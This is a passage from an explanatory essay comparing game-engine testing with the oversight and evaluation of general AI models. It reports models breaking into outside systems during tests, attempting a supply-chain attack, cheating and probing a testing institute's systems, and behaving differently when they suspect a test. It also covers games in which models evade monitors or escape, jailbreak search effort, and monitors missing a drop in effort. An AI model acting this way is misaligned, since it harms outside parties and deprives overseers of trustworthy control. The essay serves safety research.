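| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, fell on 2 and stayed the same on 3. If rises and falls had been equally likely, 8 or more of the 10 changes would be rises about 5 percent of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that error looks too small. Any set of whole-puzzle changes that fits these counts gives a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less than three standard errors rather than seven.

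The improvement is therefore probably real, but the grandmasters may not have learned the particular concepts. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may just have prompted them to look for more unusual moves. When the researchers taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, random positions from AlphaZero's games helped it less than examples of the concepts did. They did not run this comparison with the grandmasters, and they call the human study a proof of concept.

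The correct answer in this study was the move AlphaZero chose, so the grandmasters became better at predicting AlphaZero. That could keep a judge from reporting a good move as a mistake, but it would not help the judge catch a real mistake. A student who had learned to share AlphaZero's misjudgment would be marked correct.

Familiar chess ideas may not be enough to follow such a program. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 percent in its deeper ones.

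### Chess with lying advisers

A weak judge may instead have to rely on advice from stronger parties, some of them dishonest. *Deception Chess* describes a 2023 chess game in which members of the online forum LessWrong tried this. Three stronger players advised Alex, a weak player, in a game against a computer, and two of them were secretly trying to make him lose. Alex's strength was equivalent to a rating of roughly 800 to 900, and the advisers' to about 1500 to 1600. Zane, the organiser and honest adviser, guessed that the computer played at 1200 to 1300. All four people discussed the moves in a group chat for about two and a half hours.

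Alex won, but he thought it 70 percent likely that one of the liars, aphyer, was the honest adviser. Aphyer had mostly suggested good moves to gain Alex's trust and planned to betray him later, but the computer's position collapsed before aphyer had the chance.

Alex's choice on move 21 shows that the advisers' honesty was a poor guide to the quality of their advice. Zane sincerely recommended moving the queen to d5. Aphyer, the dishonest adviser, also thought this was the best move, so he invented a worry that the queen could be trapped there, and Alex chose a safer move. Engine analysis later showed that the queen could in fact have been trapped, so Aphyer's lie had saved Alex from a blunder that might have lost the game. Later Alex rejected a good pawn move from Zane because it looked like a trick.

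Alex said he judged each move on its merits instead of trying to identify the liars, and found comparing suggested moves much easier than finding good ones. This may be why he could win while trusting the wrong adviser. The computer was rated about 400 points above him, so he would normally score about 9 percent against it, and the advice may have helped. But the ratings were guesses, the computer made several simple mistakes, and Alex didn't play the same opponent without advisers.

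Zane organised only two such games, and one informal game is not enough to estimate how often a weak player would be deceived. The advisers were also not much stronger than Alex and made serious errors. A much stronger dishonest adviser would be less likely to help him by mistake.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's answers

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a strong model would simply copy a weak teacher's errors. Using language models related to GPT-4, they trained a small model on questions with correct answers, had it answer new questions, and trained a larger model on those answers, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct answers.

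They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak teacher)

If the teacher scores 60 percent, the student 70 and the strong model trained on correct answers 80, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of zero.

The results differed greatly between tasks. On 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap, and larger students recovered more. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40 percent of the gap when the teacher was only a little smaller, but almost nothing with the smallest teachers, and larger students recovered less with a given teacher. Students usually recovered only about 10 percent when predicting which of two ChatGPT answers a person would prefer.

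Burns and colleagues did not test why chess differed from the language tasks, but their methods suggest some reasons. Guessing gets half of the yes-or-no language questions right, while a chess model must choose among all the legal moves, so a weak teacher's chess answers can be wrong far more often. The language students could also learn from the teacher's uncertainty because they received its probabilities, while the chess students received only its top move. The chess students also went through their training data five times with no early stopping, compared with at most twice for the language students, which gave them more opportunity to copy the teacher's errors.

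The chess students could solve some puzzles without any puzzle training, because their original training data included games by players rated 1800 or higher. Some students that learned from very weak teachers solved fewer puzzles than the same model had solved without that training. A student can therefore have a positive PGR and still be worse than it was before training.

Different remedies worked for different tasks. On language questions, the researchers trained the student partly on the teacher's answers and partly on its own predictions, rounded to yes or no. This let the student disagree with the teacher confidently. The method raised the typical PGR from about 25 to nearly 80 percent with the smallest teacher and the largest student. In chess, the researchers used bootstrapping, in which the small model taught a slightly larger one, which taught a larger one, and so on up to the largest.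 This helped considerably because chess students learned well from teachers close to their own size. Bootstrapping helped only slightly on language questions and not at all on preferences between ChatGPT answers.

### An Elo rating for the overseer

Bootstrapping could also fail at any step, so longer chains have more chances to fail. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how many steps are best. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a model trying to evade it, and gave each language model one Elo rating as overseer and another as evader. They then calculated the overseer's chance of success from the difference between the two sides' ratings, using the same formula as for chess players.

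The researchers then related each rating to the model's general ability, measured by its Elo score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. They assumed that a model's rating stays flat while the model is too weak for the game, then rises in a straight line as general ability increases, and levels off once the model has mastered the game. They checked this on a simple game in which players take turns removing one to four tokens from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last one wins. The strongest models found the perfect strategy, after which greater general ability no longer helped.

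They tested four oversight games. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a secret killer among them. In Debate, a judge chooses between two models defending opposite answers. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a program and another reviews it. In Wargames, a model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company and another tries to stop it. The last column of the table gives the estimated chance of success with the best number of steps, when the evader starts 400 points above the overseer in general ability.

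| Game | Effect of greater general ability | Overseer succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Helps both sides, the overseer more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Helps the judge, not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Helps both sides, the evader more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Helps the overseer, hardly the evader | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate looks much better than the others partly because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. Stronger models did better at Backdoor Code because they more often produced a hidden fault that worked. When the fault did work, stronger models were no better than weaker ones at getting it past the reviewer.

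Engels and colleagues estimated the chance of success over several steps by multiplying the chances at each step. Suppose that a 1-point gain in general ability adds 1 point to both game ratings, and that a model's two ratings are equal. An overseer 400 points below its target then succeeds 9 percent of the time. Adding an intermediate model halves the gap at each step, but oversight must then succeed twice, with a 24 percent chance each time, or 6 percent overall. If overseers instead have a 400-point advantage in the game, the overall chance of success is 50 percent with one step, 58 percent with two and 56 percent with three. Extra steps therefore help only if the game favours the overseer enough.

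The estimates at 400 points depend on several untested assumptions. The models' general scores ranged only from 1103 to 1377, so the researchers extended their fitted lines well beyond the data and assumed that neither side's rating would level off. They tested single steps, not whole chains, and assumed that failures at different steps are independent. They also assumed that a successfully overseen model becomes a trustworthy overseer. The evading models were following instructions to deceive, and a model that learned to deceive during training might behave differently. The figures are therefore better evidence about which kinds of game favour an overseer than about the chance of controlling a real system.

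### How the researchers knew who was right

Each experiment withheld something from the weaker party that the researchers could use to score it.

| Experiment | Weaker party | What decided the score |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's concepts | Grandmasters | AlphaZero's own moves |
| Lying advisers | A weak chess player | The result of the game and the secret roles |
| Weak teachers | A small language model | Correct answers, puzzle solutions or people's preferences |
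| Oversight games | A weaker language model | Secret roles, correct answers, program tests or a narrator's verdict |

These standards were not equally reliable. The tests in Backdoor Code showed whether a program gave a wrong output, but in Wargames another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrated the story and decided whether the AI had escaped. A mistake by that model would be recorded as a success or failure of oversight.

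Researchers can calculate the performance gap recovered only for tasks with known answers, because every term in the formula requires them. When Burns and colleagues used a much weaker teacher to train models to predict people's preferences, the students often improved at first and then got worse as they copied the teacher's errors. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap, but a real supervisor, without the correct answers, could not have seen the decline or identified that moment.

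Success on tasks with known answers may not carry over to tasks beyond human ability. Burns and colleagues point out that their models were trained on a great deal of human writing, which probably included questions like those in the tests, so a weak teacher may only have had to bring out what the models had already seen. A superhuman model's best knowledge might not appear in any human text. Such a model might also be very good at predicting what people would say, and so might copy a human teacher's mistakes more readily than the models in these experiments copied a smaller model's.

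## Which of these checks work on general models

Developers' tests of game engines depended on five conditions: the rules determine the result, games are easy to repeat, players choose from a closed list of legal actions, everyone agrees that success means winning, and an engine behaves the same way in a test as in a match. General models meet few of these conditions fully, and how well an engine test works on a general model depends on which conditions the task still meets.

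### What changes outside a game

Some tasks still have a rule that settles whether an answer is right. A program passes or fails its tests, and a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof. No such rule decides whether a summary is fair or a research plan is promising.

Repetition costs much more. Fishtest played over half a million games before Stockfish's developers accepted Dubslow's patch. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests new models, ran one cybersecurity test 43 times, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If a fault appears in 1 percent of runs, there is a 65 percent chance that it won't appear in any of 43 runs. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that soaring computing costs are squeezing the researchers who evaluate the most advanced models.

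A chess player has 20 possible first moves, but a tester cannot foresee everything that a model might try if it can run commands on a computer. UK AISI describes a cybersecurity test that a setup mistake had made impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own testing systems.

General models also have no single measure of success. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmark results into one index, on which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, compared them on tasks from Epoch's own work, and people graded the results by hand. Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Fable, and none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

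### Proofs about ordinary software

A proof checker can settle some questions about software as firmly as an endgame database settles an ending. Until recently, such proofs took too much expert work for most projects. Experts spent about two person-years building seL4, the core of an operating system, and twenty proving it correct. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude, its family of models, had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use). Anthropic did this work with a company called Theorem.

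*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. Many open-source libraries already have a fuzz harness, a small program that feeds the library random data to see whether it crashes. Anthropic's system compiles the library and harness into one program, adding checks that turn invalid memory accesses into crashes. It then uses formal descriptions of the processor and operating system to generate an exact statement that this program never crashes. Claude writes a proof of the statement, and the proof checker in Rocq, a theorem prover, accepts or rejects it.

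If Claude finds a bug, it patches the library and proves the statement for the patched version. Claude could make the proof easier by removing anything that might crash, so the developers penalised patches, logged all of them and audited the logs.

Each proof covers every input smaller than 64 megabytes, while ordinary fuzzing tries only a limited number of inputs. The project covered 239 harnesses and found hundreds of bugs, some of which appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes. One was a memory error in libexpat, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A typical proof is about 600,000 lines long, but a separate program checks it, so nobody has to read it or trust the model that wrote it.

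People do have to read the statement, because a correct proof of the wrong statement can leave a bug in place. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small library that reads data in pieces. It should limit each read to the number of bytes that remain, but it mistakenly limits it to the total size of the data. If the data is 64 bytes long and a program makes two 40-byte reads in a row, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end. The harness opens the data, reads once and closes it, so it never triggers the bug. Claude could therefore prove that the harness never crashes, but a program that read its data in several pieces would still be at risk.

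This example is invented, so it doesn't show how often such bugs remain in the 123 libraries. But the gap is real, because a typical fuzz harness makes one fixed series of calls. Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that turn their input into any legal series of calls, and have published them for 29 libraries. Proofs about these harnesses are harder because they must cover series of any length. AI agents worked out which series are legal from each library's code and documentation, and the researchers checked the harnesses by hand. An error in the rules for legal series could again hide a bug, just as a list of perft positions misses the cases nobody thought of.

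A compression program called lean-zip shows where bugs can survive in practice. Ten AI agents wrote it and proved it correct with the theorem prover Lean. One of the main theorems states that, for any data smaller than a gigabyte,

decompress(compress(data)) = data

A compressor that left every file unchanged would also satisfy this equation, so the theorem is useful only together with the project's proofs about the compression format. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reports that a Claude agent attacked lean-zip with more than 105 million test runs. The agent found no memory faults in lean-zip's own code, but found two bugs that the proofs did not cover.

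One bug was in the part that opens ZIP archives, which the agents had proved nothing about. A tiny archive could list a file size of several exabytes, and the program crashed when it tried to reserve that much memory. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, which every Lean program needs to run. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. If n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wrapped around to 23. The runtime then reserved 23 bytes and tried to read far more than that into them. Kingsrow's lost game had a similar cause, an error in the code around a correct endgame database.

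Programmers can also use consistency checks when they have no full definition of correct behaviour. For example, sorting a list twice should give the same result as sorting it once. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues built an agent that infers such properties from the code and tests them on many generated inputs. It found bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, three of the most widely used Python packages. An agent can infer a property that the programmer never intended, and the researchers validated its findings extensively by hand before reporting them.

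### Matches that need a judge

Stockfish's developers can compare two versions without understanding either one's moves, because the rules determine which one won. If two models each write a research proposal, somebody has to judge which is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could judge proposals in AI safety research.

They first had to establish which proposals were better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and four of ten researchers experienced in the field scored each one. At first, one researcher's preference matched another's only 53 percent of the time, which is close to chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores, and agreement rose to 68 percent for high-confidence judgments. The final test used 92 pairs in which one proposal was at least two points better on a five-point scale. Estimated agreement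 on these pairs was 77 percent.

Claude Fable 5, the best of the 19 models, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60 percent of the time. With 92 pairs, the standard error is about 5 points, so this result is barely distinguishable from guessing, and the other 18 models' results are consistent with guessing.

A weak judge makes a match much longer. Suppose model A's work is truly better than B's in a share s of the comparisons, and the judge picks the better work with probability a, whichever model wrote it. A then wins a share of

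½ + (2a − 1)(s − ½)

With a = 0.77, A's lead shrinks to 54 percent of its true size, and with a = 0.6 it shrinks to 20 percent. The number of comparisons needed grows with the inverse square of the lead, so a tester would need about 3.4 times as many comparisons with the first judge as with a perfect one, and 25 times as many with the second. These figures assume the researchers' preferences are correct, which they may not be.

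More comparisons don't help if the judge's errors favour one side. Hong reports that models preferred their own output to better work by people. A developer who used such a model to compare its writing with a person's would become more confident in the wrong answer as the number of comparisons grew. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, some models changed the probability they gave to a preference by up to 25 percentage points. The researchers averaged over both orders, much as Fishtest plays each opening with both colours. This cancels any advantage from coming first, but not a model's preference for its own style.

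The judges also favoured proposals that directly answered the question behind them, despite instructions not to focus on this. Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. If its overall score of 60 percent comes from the same setup, it was right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs that shared a question, which is much worse than guessing. Models did 17 points better on those 18 pairs when the researchers hid the question, so showing it caused part of the failure.

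A commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither side had enough time. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models could not search the web. Fable 5 scored 48 percent at its lowest effort setting and 60 percent at its highest, but it was the only one of five models that improved with more reasoning in both versions of the test.

*TASTE* has the same limit as the old chess tests that counted only the grandmaster's move as correct. A model with better judgment than the researchers would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. *TASTE* can therefore show whether a model can stand in for an experienced researcher, but not whether it has surpassed one.

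Developers have an easier time where a clear score exists. Baig and colleagues point out that most efforts to automate research concentrate on fields with such scores, including mathematics and software engineering. Developers in those fields can test their work without a judge, as Stockfish's developers do on Fishtest, although a score can still mislead them, as scores on chess test positions sometimes did.

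### Attackers and safeguards

The closest counterpart to the opponents trained to beat KataGo is a person or program that looks for jailbreaks, which are ways to make a model ignore its safety rules. A universal jailbreak works on many different requests, as the cyclic attack works in many different games. UK AISI's testers found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours.

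Those hours are comparable to the computing power that Tseng and colleagues needed to train an attacker against KataGo. Both measure the effort needed to find an attack, and both are only upper limits, because the next attacker may need less. Testing a new model with old jailbreaks would give much weaker evidence. KataGo learned to beat the original cyclic attacker but still lost many games to a retrained one. Several hours of work will deter casual users but is a small obstacle for a determined group of experts.

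Nobody can replace these searches with an exact calculation like the one for Cepheus. A prompt of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ forms. That is far more than the number of decision points in no-limit hold'em, which is already too large for anyone to compute an exact best response. Attackers of language models also lack the clear reward that KataGo's attacker had. The rules of Go determine who won, but somebody has to judge whether a model's forbidden answer is correct and detailed enough to do harm.

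### Faults found in real systems

Records of what models did can expose faults that no test was designed to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to it. Nobody needed to judge how well the models hacked to see that something had gone wrong, because the systems belonged to outsiders who had no part in the test.

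Anthropic found three of the incidents by having an AI agent search roughly 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did. That search missed a set of transcripts from runs in which the model had internet access, and the fourth incident was in that set. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs such as public internet addresses and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

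The second search is reassuring mainly because it was large. Finding four known incidents again is weak evidence that it would find an unknown one, because a search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time. Claude also did the reviewing, so it may share a blind spot with the models under review, just as Nalimov's checking program shared code with his table generator.

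In a separate incident, UK AISI was testing Claude Mythos 5 and had deliberately given it internet access. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic reports that in 9 of the 43 runs (21 percent), the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In one run it attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on.

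In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran the model in simulated copies of the test, much as a chess programmer returns to the position where an engine went wrong. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. That fails a consistency check, since the answer and the action can't both be right. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less markedly.

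### Models that suspect a test

No engine developer built a test for whether a program behaves differently when someone is testing it. An engine lacks the information to do this, and nothing in its development encourages it. Stockfish, for example, receives a position, the time left and a few settings, which do not reveal whether the game is part of a championship or a Fishtest run, and its developers keep changes only for their effect on play. Engines did sometimes behave differently in tests and in matches, for instance when memory left over from an earlier search changed Stockfish's next one. These were ordinary bugs, which developers could look for by making test and match conditions the same.

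General models are trained on a lot of text about how people test models, and they can often recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes this ability, called evaluation awareness, from evaluation invariance, the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. A highly aware model can still be invariant, and its test results would then be as informative as a game engine's.

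Models now very commonly show awareness that they may be being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that when UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, in 96 percent of cases. Anthropic's figure for the same model is 43 percent, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic used a narrower measure, since a model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on the thought, and Anthropic counted only transcripts in which internal signs of awareness were connected to a choice the model made.

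cheema objects that the 43 percent doesn't show how awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. The direction matters a great deal. A model that behaves better under observation will look safer in tests than it is. A model that becomes reckless because it thinks nothing is real will look worse in tests, unless it also mistakes a real situation for a simulated one, as Mythos 5 did. For this reason Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count harmful behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model wrote that it thought the situation was simulated.

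A tester can measure invariance with a consistency check, by giving the model the same task with and without signs of a test and comparing the results. The second version is hard to make convincing. If the model suspects a test in both versions, equal results don't show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one.

A test may not show how a model behaves in use, so developers also rely on monitors to catch faults as they happen. A monitor is typically another model that reads an agent's actions and written reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties of new models that make monitoring possible and found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than expected.

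### Engine tests and their counterparts

Each of the first seven rows in the table pairs an engine test with its nearest counterpart for general models. The last row applies to all of them.

| Method | Condition | Present counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Perft and other checks of the rules code | Exact rules | Automatic tests of programs that a model writes |
| Endgame databases | A full definition of the correct result | Machine-checked proofs about software |
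| Self-play matches | A rule that picks the winner, and cheap games | Comparisons by a human or model judge |
| Exact best response | A complete list of actions | None |
| Consistency checks | A relation that must hold exactly | Related forecasts, properties of code, answers compared with actions |
| Trained opponents | A clear goal for the attacker, and many attempts | Searches for jailbreaks |
| Faults in matches and public use | Somebody who notices the fault and can confirm it | Searches of transcripts, and monitors |
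| All of these | The same behaviour in tests and in use | Tasks with and without signs of a test |

### Reasons for optimism and for doubt

An optimist can argue that developers will move more work into the rows where the conditions hold. A model can now write proofs that once took experts decades of combined work, and a checker can reject an invalid proof however capable the model is. Even if people can't follow a strong model's code, they can require a proof with it and spend their time on the statement being proved.

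The history of game engines also gives reason for optimism. No single test made an engine reliable. Perft missed Colossus's false mate, self-play matches missed KataGo's weakness, and a consistency check missed the errors in Chinook's database, but other methods found these problems. Developers of general models can combine imperfect tests in the same way. They also have evidence that engine developers never had, because they can read much of a model's reasoning and its answers to questions about what it did.

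A pessimist can reply that the checks are strongest where people needed them least. A proof checker can confirm that a library never crashes, but not that a model's advice is honest or its judgment good, because nobody can define those qualities precisely enough. Even under the ideal conditions of Go, which has exact rules, a clear winner and a closed list of moves, KataGo still lost to new attackers after years of repairs. A general model has far more ways to fail, and its testers can make far fewer attempts to find them.

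The pessimist also argues that a model that recognises tests can make them all fail together. Suppose three tests each miss a fault 20 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, all three miss it less than 1 percent of the time. If they all miss it for the same reason, such as the model behaving well whenever it detects signs of a test, the second and third tests add nothing. Combining tests worked for game engines because the tests missed different faults.

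The main disagreement is therefore over how far the tests used on general models miss the same problems, and there is little direct evidence on this. In OpenAI's case, the monitors mostly missed the drop in effort, but the matched tasks revealed it because the model's effort changed with the description of the work. A model that recognised the comparison as a test could have put the same effort into both versions, and OpenAI would have seen no difference.
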